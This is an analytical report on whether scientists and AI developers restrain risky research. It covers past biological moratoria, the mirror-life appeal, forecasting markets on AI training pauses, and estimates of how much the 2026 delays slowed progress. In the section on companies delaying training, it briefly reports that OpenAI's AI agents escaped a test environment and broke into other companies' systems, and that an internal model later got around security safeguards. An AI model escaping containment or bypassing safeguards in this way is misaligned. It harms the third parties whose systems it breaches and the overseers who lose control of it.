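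Human cloning became a public issue in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and asked privately funded scientists to hold back. That September a federation of American biological societies backed a voluntary five-year moratorium. A few people outside mainstream science defied it. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, said he would clone people, and a company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

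No one has verified the birth of a cloned person, but the moratorium may have prevented very little because cloning was so difficult. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and researchers did not report cloning monkeys by the same method until 2018.

Xenotransplantation means putting animal cells or organs into people. In 1997 London researchers found that a virus carried in pigs' own DNA could infect human cells in a dish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped trials with pig tissue that October, then let them resume once companies could test for the virus. In February 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and colleagues asked in *Nature Medicine* for a halt to all trials until the public had debated whether to accept the risk of a new epidemic. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly recommended a moratorium in January 1999, but the FDA preferred to supervise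 trials case by case. Pig organs took much longer than pig tissue to reach patients, mainly because the human body rejects them violently. Surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a patient in January 2022.

In 2003 ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada, called on governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which contain particles so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. But that December President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised against a moratorium, though they wanted industry to limit the release of loose nanoparticles.

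SCoPEx was a Harvard plan to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, to study whether reflective particles could cool the Earth. The first flight, planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, the project's advisory committee recommended waiting, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The scientists had wanted to go ahead. The halt applied only to SCoPEx, and in 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, without asking permission.

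### Mirror life

The most recent appeal concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not recognise it.

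Several teams had begun to take steps towards mirror cells. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, called the idea "inherently incredibly cool" (Zimmer, 2024). The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt was growing more worried. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy began to fund his research on biological risks, including mirror life, in 2019, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but he got no such reassurance.

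A few insiders therefore had almost three years' notice that some kind of warning might come. Outsiders could see the 1992 letter, which had led to nothing, and grants that suggested funders liked the idea.

On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published their appeal. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, could not rule out a mirror bacterium that would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. Most of the authors had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. They recommended that:

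- nobody should permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they will not pay for it;
- governments and others should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a full set of mirror proteins;
- research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, should continue without new restrictions, as should most work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

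Adamala and colleagues set no end date for their request, although they would reconsider it if compelling evidence of safety emerged. They also rejected in advance the compromise that ended the 1974 moratorium, when scientists at Asilomar agreed to continue with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They argue that this would not be good enough for mirror bacteria, because once someone had made a weakened one, removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy.

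Support spread quickly but produced few binding rules. In February 2025, after another conference at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that directs donors' money to science, explained why it would not fund work towards mirror organisms. Ireland reports that several other US funders have taken a similar position, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

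In 2026 the statements came from higher-level institutions. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief asked for international guardrails well before anyone could make a mirror organism. The American security organisation NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly reaffirmed that nobody should ever create one. The British government promised to work on the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), which also listed a forthcoming meeting with the National University of Singapore.

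No one is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, but in February 2026 there was still no formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed by this, because not trying to create mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

Scientists find it harder to agree on how far short of a mirror bacterium they should stop. Many regard the mirror ribosome as the critical step. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs cheaply but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 appeal and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants a line well short of a mirror bacterium. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, he said that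 some possible lines "are being eroded right now".

Some scientists also think the danger is overstated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, but computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few would. The evidence on immune evasion is less certain, and the centre has offered grants to study it without building anything close to a mirror bacterium.

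Mirror life is the hardest of the nine cases to classify. A self-restraint norm in the full sense covers work that is already feasible, and mirror life is estimated to be 10 to 30 years away, so no such norm has had a real test here. But some researchers did abandon a goal that had excited them and that they could have kept pursuing. They gave up more than the 2019 call on germline editing required of its signatories.

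### The nine cases together

A case counts as a success if the requested halt, or one close to it, took effect and the people it covered observed it for the full period requested. If the request gave no end date, they must have observed it for at least a year.

| Dispute | Request | Response | Did the halt take hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Withhold results that could help someone build a bomb | French physicists refused; American journals later screened papers | Yes, at the second attempt |
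| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Defer two types of experiment until a conference | Laboratories waited about seven months | Yes |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Do not clone people for five years | Scientific societies agreed; the US withheld federal money | Doubtful, because it may have been too difficult anyway |
| Xenotransplantation, 1998 | Stop trials until the public has debated the risk | The FDA let trials continue under supervision | No |
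| Nanotechnology, 2003 | Stop commercial production of new nanomaterials | Governments spent more on the field | No |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Curtail certain virus experiments until someone has assessed the risks | The US paused funding for 38 months | Yes, for federally funded work |
| Germline editing, 2019 | Governments should pledge not to allow edited babies for perhaps five years | Governments made no such pledge, though most clinicians held back | No |
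| SCoPEx, 2021 | Cancel a test flight | The launch company withdrew; Harvard later ended the project | Doubtful, because outsiders stopped a single experiment |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Do not create mirror organisms | Some researchers gave up the goal; some funders refused support | Doubtful, because nobody can do it yet |

### A rough base rate

With so few cases, the plain success rate can be misleading. Someone who has seen two appeals fail should not conclude that appeals never work. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

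(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no cases it gives 50%, and with two failures it gives 25% instead of zero. The two imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

Six of the nine disputes have a reasonably clear outcome under the definition, and three of them succeeded. The estimate is (3 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 50%.

| Choice | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the six clearer cases | 3 | 6 | 50% |
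| Add cloning, SCoPEx and mirror life as successes | 6 | 9 | 64% |
| Also count germline editing as a success, because most clinicians held back | 7 | 9 | 73% |
| Add cloning, SCoPEx and mirror life as failures | 3 | 9 | 36% |
| Also count gain-of-function research as a failure, because many virologists opposed the halt | 2 | 9 | 27% |

Other choices change the six-case estimate of 50% less. Counting the failed fission request of 1939 as a separate case lowers it to 44%, and counting the influenza researchers' 2012 moratorium as a separate success raises it to 56%. With both changes, the estimate remains 50%.

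Even if everyone agreed on how to code the cases, the true success rate could differ widely from the observed one by chance. Laplace's rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, three successes in six cases give a 95% range of 18% to 82% for the true rate.

The figure also depends heavily on what someone wants to predict. The 1974 moratorium is the only case in which scientists around the world clearly stopped feasible experiments at their colleagues' request, without a government or funder stopping them. By that standard, there is one success in nine and the estimate falls to 18%. Even this may be too high, because the 1974 moratorium is why most people are interested in the subject.

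A base rate is therefore a starting point, to be used only until there is better evidence. In March 2019, someone who knew nothing about germline editing might have given the call for a moratorium a 50% chance of success, but anyone who had read the academies' reports had good reason to put it at around 3%.

### Testing the early signs

Five early signs seem like plausible predictors of whether restraint will succeed. The table shows how many of the three clear successes and three clear failures had each sign. For fission, it uses the second attempt, in 1940.

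| Early sign | Successes with the sign | Failures with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A leader in the field had already held back | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| There was a recent trigger | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| A funder or other body could already stop most of the work | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| The request was narrow and temporary | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Commercial stakes were low | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Some leaders had already held back their own work, including Szilard, Berg and the mirror life researchers who gave up their goal. Their restraint showed that they were sincere, and they understood the work well enough for colleagues to take their fears seriously. Gain-of-function research is the exception among the successes. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had paused their experiments in 2012, but by 2014 they had resumed them and opposed a halt. Setting an example is not enough on its own, since Joliot-Curie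 still published in 1939 after Szilard delayed his own papers.

A trigger helps predict that scientists will appeal for a halt, and roughly when, but it is a poor guide to whether the halt will take hold. The pig virus in 1997 and the gene-edited twins in 2018 were both startling, yet neither led to the moratorium that scientists later requested. Mirror life had no accident or startling experiment, so the timing of the 2024 appeal is particularly hard to explain from public events.

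The next sign is a body with the power to stop the work. The NIH or the wider US government had that power in 1974 and 2014, and the journals had it in 1940. The FDA had just as much power over American xenotransplantation trials in 1998 but chose not to use it. If the body must also be willing to stop the work, the sign separates the successes from the failures in all six cases. But a funder's willingness to impose a halt is most of what a forecaster is trying to predict, and in 2014 the officials kept theirs private until the announcement.

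Narrow requests did slightly better than broad ones, perhaps because the people who write them know what their colleagues will accept. Berg's group, for example, left out experiments for which it thought it could not win support. If so, a campaign group could not improve its chances much by copying the wording of a narrow request.

Several people involved in the recombinant DNA debate later described financial interests as an obstacle to restraint. Berg said in 2001, in remarks that Peterson reproduces, that the Asilomar model would no longer work so well because newer issues were often "entwined with economic self-interest" and with ethical and religious conflict. He added that scientists in the 1970s had settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. The lawyer Alexander Capron and Renie Schapiro argued that even scientists who urged strong restraint would now face suspicion,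 because people might think they were trying to hold back a competitor's technology. The historian Susan Wright was more sceptical about the original episode, and called it a myth that most scientists under competitive pressure could judge their own work dispassionately.

Mirror life is a partial test of Berg's explanation. He expected another Asilomar-style conference on a contentious issue to end in acrimony, yet the one in 2025 produced broad agreement on mirror life. This fits his reasoning, because the usual obstacles were missing. JCVI, where one of the appeal's lead authors works, describes interest in making mirror bacteria as purely academic in *Risks of mirror bacteria*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which appear to offer little to anyone, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. The commercial interest is in mirror molecules, which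 the appeal deliberately left alone.

### How much one sign is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears before successes than before failures. Low commercial stakes preceded all three successes and one of the three failures, so the ratio is 3/3 divided by 1/3, or 3. Laplace's correction adds one to each count and two to each total, which changes the shares to 4/5 (80%) and 2/5 (40%) and lowers the ratio to 2.

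A forecaster can adjust the base rate for an early sign by multiplying the odds. A 50% base rate means odds of 1 to 1. Low commercial stakes double them to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

Reclassifying a single disputed case can change this result noticeably. Germline editing counts as low-stakes here because no company was openly trying to make edited babies in 2019. If the fertility industry's interest was already substantial, there are no low-stakes failures, which doubles the ratio to 4 and raises the probability to 80%. If recombinant DNA counts as high-stakes because Stanford was preparing its patent application, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. Adding the three doubtful cases as low-stakes successes raises the ratio only to about 2.2.

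Multiplying the ratios for all five signs would also be a mistake. Research with little commercial value usually depends on public money, so low stakes and a powerful funder tend to occur together and are partly the same evidence.

Chance could easily have produced the pattern. Four of the six clear cases had low commercial stakes. If low stakes had nothing to do with success, there would be 15 equally likely ways to distribute them among the six cases, and in three of those (20%) all the successes would have low stakes. Testing five unrelated signs with the same odds would give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that looks this good. If low stakes occurred in 80% of successes and 40% of failures, it would take roughly 45 cases, split evenly between successes and failures, to have a good chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard.

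Whoever codes the signs already knows how each dispute ended, so hindsight bias could also affect a judgement such as whether commercial stakes were "low" in 1974. Adding more cases would not solve this problem.

The signs also become visible at different times. A year before an appeal, an outsider can usually find out who funds the work and whether companies stand to profit from it. Often only insiders know that a leading scientist has privately decided to hold back, as was largely the case with Berg. Nobody can judge whether a request is narrow until someone has drafted it. Even if all five signs worked, an outsider could confidently use only two of them at the twelve-month checkpoint.

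Forecasts written down in advance would avoid the problem of hindsight. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* (2025) asked whether, by the end of 2030, at least one of nine named foundations and companies would restrict mirror biology research or require special oversight of it. None had done so when the question opened in June 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy's refusal does not count because the organisation is not one of the nine. The question closed to new forecasts in July 2026, and its organisers do not plan to score them.

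## What did forecasters expect of AI developers, and what happened?

Forecasters have estimated how likely AI developers were to restrain their work by particular dates, which almost nobody did for the biological episodes. They thought it very unlikely that a leading company would announce a pause in training before 2026, and none seems to have done so. In early June 2026, traders saw only about a 10% chance that any of four companies would pause AI work for safety reasons by the end of the year, but two of the four had done something like that by the end of November. Forecasters considered joint restraint by several companies even less likely, and it has not happened so far.

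The forecasts are about four frontier developers, which are companies that train the most capable AI models. The four are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2025

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people state probabilities for future events and the site combines them. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) opened on March 1, 2024. For the answer to be yes, at least one of the three companies had to announce before January 1, 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, and give safety as the reason. (A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model.)

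To count as pausing, a company had to stop all of its very large training runs and announce the pause. According to *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on the play-money market Manifold, the pause could be any length, so one week would have been enough.

The combined forecast on Metaculus was 5% from 82 people, probably in October 2024. By about January 2025 it was 3% from 83 people, with a typical range of 1% to 10%, and close to the deadline it was 0.1%. Traders on Manifold thought the event more likely and at one point gave it a 12% chance.

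An older Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), opened on May 17, 2023 and also ran to the end of 2025. The statement had to commit the companies to constraining their AI's capabilities. Near the deadline, 59 forecasters together gave this a 0.5% chance. Metaculus users doubted that rivals would cooperate even in less demanding ways, giving a 7% chance that every frontier developer would be working with at least one other on safety or alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at the start of 2030.

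Neither event seems to have happened by its deadline. If neither did, the forecasts of 5% and 3% have Brier scores (squared errors) of 0.0025 and 0.0009. These are excellent scores, but someone who knew nothing about AI and gave 0% to every unusual event would have scored slightly better.

### A market on any safety pause before 2027

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%.

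The rules of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract are much broader than those on Metaculus. The contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research" for safety reasons. The evidence has to come from the companies' own releases or the *New York Times*. The rules set no minimum size or length, so read literally, they would cover a company that shelved one small experiment because it looked dangerous.

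ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* was priced at 10% on June 3, 2026, with 212 days left. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* was at 13% at about the same time. The difference means little, because hardly anyone was trading. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trades in the previous 24 hours and about $5,000 since the market opened, so one person could probably have moved the price. Traders may also have been thinking of a dramatic halt, as the title suggests, and paid little attention to the detailed rules.

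Kalshi barred employees of the four companies, and anyone else with important non-public information, from trading, so the price was supposed to reflect only public signals. People at OpenAI or Anthropic could have thought a pause was likely even if the price was low.

It is unclear how the price moved after the middle of June, or whether Kalshi has already settled the contract.

On October 10, users of Polymarket, another prediction market, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic alone would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). That is about 2.4% per day over three weeks, almost fifty times the 0.05% per day implied four months earlier by a 10% chance over 212 days, although the two contracts may have defined a pause differently.

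### Why the odds fall as a deadline nears

Like an outsider's estimates in the summer of 1974, forecasts with a fixed deadline normally fall as time runs out. Suppose the chance of an announcement is h every week and n weeks remain. The chance of at least one announcement before the deadline is then

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

In mid-October 2024, about 63 weeks remained on the Metaculus question about large training runs, so a forecast of 5% implied a weekly chance of roughly 0.08%. If forecasters had learned nothing new, their forecasts should have been 4% in mid-January 2025, with 50 weeks left, and 0.08% with one week left. Their actual forecasts were about 3% and 0.1%. The shrinking time left can therefore explain most of the fall from 5% to 0.1%, which doesn't mean that forecasters became fifty times as sceptical.

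The forecast for a joint statement fell more abruptly, from 2.8% to 0.5% in a single week. The passage of time alone could explain this drop only if the deadline was by then less than two days away. Otherwise, some forecasters had probably left old estimates in place and corrected them that week.

By the same arithmetic, Kalshi's early-June probability of 10% should have fallen to about 1.3% by December 5 if there had been no relevant news. A much higher price on that date would mean traders thought a pause had already happened or was about to.

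The assumption of a constant weekly chance is doubtful for AI. If companies become more likely to pause as their models become more dangerous, a forecast for one year is a poor guide to the next. Extending Metaculus's 5% to the end of 2026 at the same weekly rate gives only about 9%, close to what Kalshi's traders paid in June. Both groups may have wrongly expected 2026 to be much like the years before it.

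### Calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later, so signing was poor evidence of what a person would do.

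In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pausing "made little sense back then". Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so there was no good way to use the extra time. An outsider who knew this argument in 2023 could have predicted that Anthropic would ignore the letter but might support a slowdown later.

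That support came on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little human input. The company suggested a global coordination mechanism, loosely modelled on nuclear missile agreements, and said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed.

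Several experts did not believe anything would follow. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance there will be a slowdown", called a pause "literally impossible" and added that Musk would never slow down. He also doubted that Anthropic meant it. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train".

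On July 28 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such tools might include ways to check whether a rival has slowed down.

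The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later. Unlike the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the statement did not require its signatories to stop anything, so a forecaster who treated it as a promise of restraint would have read too much into it.

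The statement was still a useful public signal, because the people asking for a way to slow down now included some of those who decide what to train. The 2023 letter had mainly put pressure on companies from outside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording.

In the September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The other was OpenAI's security incident in July. The essay has a three-step plan:

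1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

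Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Only the first step was a firm commitment, and it did not by itself delay any model.

### Two companies delay training

OpenAI appears to have been the first developer to pause training. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios does not say how long the pause lasted or which models it covered. OpenAI also said it had deactivated an unreleased research model involved in the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

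OpenAI's public safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. In early June, a reader of the policy could have known what sort of event might lead to a pause, but it was harder to estimate how likely such an event was before the end of the year. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached the critical level, though OpenAI did not confirm it.

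OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

According to Amodei (2026), neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

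Anthropic will extend the delay in training its latest AI model if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is less contradictory than it seems, because he was rejecting a general halt, while Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model and continued its other research. Still, someone who relied on his stated opposition to pausing might have given too low a probability to the company's own delay.

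Outsiders also have trouble telling a real sacrifice from a convenient one. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the next stage anyway. Others replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay, and that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders can't settle the question from the announcement alone, though the evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to.

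In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. This should not count in favour of a forecast that developers would restrain themselves, because the company had no choice and the suspension affected the use of finished models.

### Joint restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic decided separately to delay, and neither made its decision depend on what the other did. No group of frontier developers is known to have agreed to hold back a defined kind of training.

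The closest AI developers came to a joint commitment was a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord would probably not have satisfied Metaculus's question about a joint statement, even with a later deadline, because rules on how companies supervise their work do not limit how capable their models become.

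Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own on November 30. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The heads of two rival companies were now asking for limits on the same day. This makes a future agreement more plausible than it looked in June, but the shared limits are still only proposed.

### How much time did the delay buy?

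Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, that delay could erase about half of its lead.

The six-week delay probably postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates a median setback of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The setback is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research and can keep improving its methods while the training run waits. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even if it were off by several days, the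 setback would still be much shorter than six weeks.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Each wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but there would be one for every such model. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice as AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

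*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It estimates a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. Longer waits help less than one might hope because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

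| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new frontier model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
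| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which assumes that the cap would start in January 2027. In its example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power to make its AI more capable. A cap would force the company to shift most of that power to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean think that even a year under the cap would most likely be too short to prevent a disaster, and that the time should be used to put more durable rules in place.

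Critics of Anthropic disagree with Amodei about how much time is necessary. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to about 85. If the estimates in the table are roughly right, the comparison is harsh but fair about the measures Anthropic has taken on its own, and less fair to the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer.

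### Which forecasts did badly?

The Brier scores below are provisional where the terms or the official result are unclear.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces a halt to all large training runs before 2026 | 5%, later 3% | No known announcement | 0.0025 and 0.0009 |
| At least three companies commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 0.5% | No known statement | 0.000025 |
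| Any of four companies pauses any AI work for safety before 2027 | 10% to 13% in June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training | 0.76 to 0.81 if the answer is yes |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | Anthropic announced a delay on November 30 | 0.16 if the answer is no |
| There will be a slowdown | "Zero chance" in June 2026 | Two companies delayed training, but not jointly | 0 or 1, depending on the meaning |

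Kalshi's traders did worst among those who put a number on their forecast. OpenAI's pause in July should probably have counted under the exchange's broad terms, and its delay in September and Anthropic's in November strengthen the case. Someone could still object that Anthropic only postponed a run it had not begun, which is different from pausing one. That objection is weaker for OpenAI, since Altman himself spoke of a pause.

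The 10% forecast was probably too low, even given what the public knew on June 3. The terms covered any research at four companies for seven months, and at least one of those companies had publicly promised to pause if the danger became serious enough. A forecast of 25% or 30% would have been easy to defend, and would have scored 0.56 or 0.49 respectively. Still, a bad score on one question does not prove that 10% was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

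The Metaculus forecasters were right about the questions they faced, but the deadline helped them, because OpenAI's first reported pause came less than seven months later. If the question about large training runs had stayed open until the end of 2026, OpenAI's September delay might well have counted, since it covered the company's most powerful models. The earlier rate implies a forecast of 9% for that longer period, which would then have scored about 0.83. The low estimates were good forecasts for 2024 and 2025, but they are not evidence that developers would never pause.

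Polymarket's traders came close to predicting Anthropic's delay but apparently got the month wrong. Anthropic postponed a run due to begin in November, and the public learned of it a month after the traders' deadline. The traders deserve some credit for getting the direction and the company right, although their score depends entirely on the date.

Many people also assumed that no company would slow down alone. Axios reported in July that industry leaders believed "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao's claim has held up, because neither company stopped altogether. The claim Axios reported is stronger, because it covers slowing down as well as stopping. It looks wrong after Anthropic's six-week delay, unless rivals overtake Anthropic in that time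 and it regrets the decision.

Giansiracusa's forecast of "zero chance" is harder to judge. He was responding to a proposal for a coordinated slowdown, and there has not been one. Progress in general has not obviously slowed either. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On the most natural reading, his forecast still stands, but if he meant that no company would delay anything, it was wrong within two months.

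A forecast of zero is hard to justify whether or not a slowdown happens. If there is never a slowdown, saying 0% instead of 1% improves the Brier score by only 0.0001, and if there is one, it worsens the score by about 0.02. Giansiracusa also gave no deadline, so his forecast can never be confirmed, though a coordinated slowdown in 2030 would still prove it wrong.

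## How far do the biological cases carry over to AI developers?

The biological cases carry over fairly well to a single AI company that delays some of its own work, but badly to a joint halt by several companies or countries. A chief executive can postpone a training run much as Paul Berg gave up an experiment in his own laboratory. A joint halt would need a way to check on rivals who could gain a fortune by cheating, which biologists managed without in 1974.

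### Six points of comparison

| Compared with biology | Does it make restraint less likely? | Does it make restraint harder to time? |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce a halt | Yes for binding halts, no for single-company delays | Yes |
| How many actors must agree | No | Yes for joint halts, because of antitrust law |
| Commercial stakes | Yes, especially for long halts | No clear effect |
| Rivalry between companies and states | Yes for joint halts | Yes |
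| Whether anyone can verify a halt | Yes for long joint halts | No clear effect |
| How immediate the risk looks | No | No |

In 1974 and 2014 the US government paid for most of the relevant American research and could stop it by withholding money. AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a government would need a law or an order to stop one. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is only "morally binding", in Trump's words, though Basu reports that it vaguely mentions future laws. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials could change their minds after a disaster, and, as in 2014, outsiders might hear nothing until the announcement.

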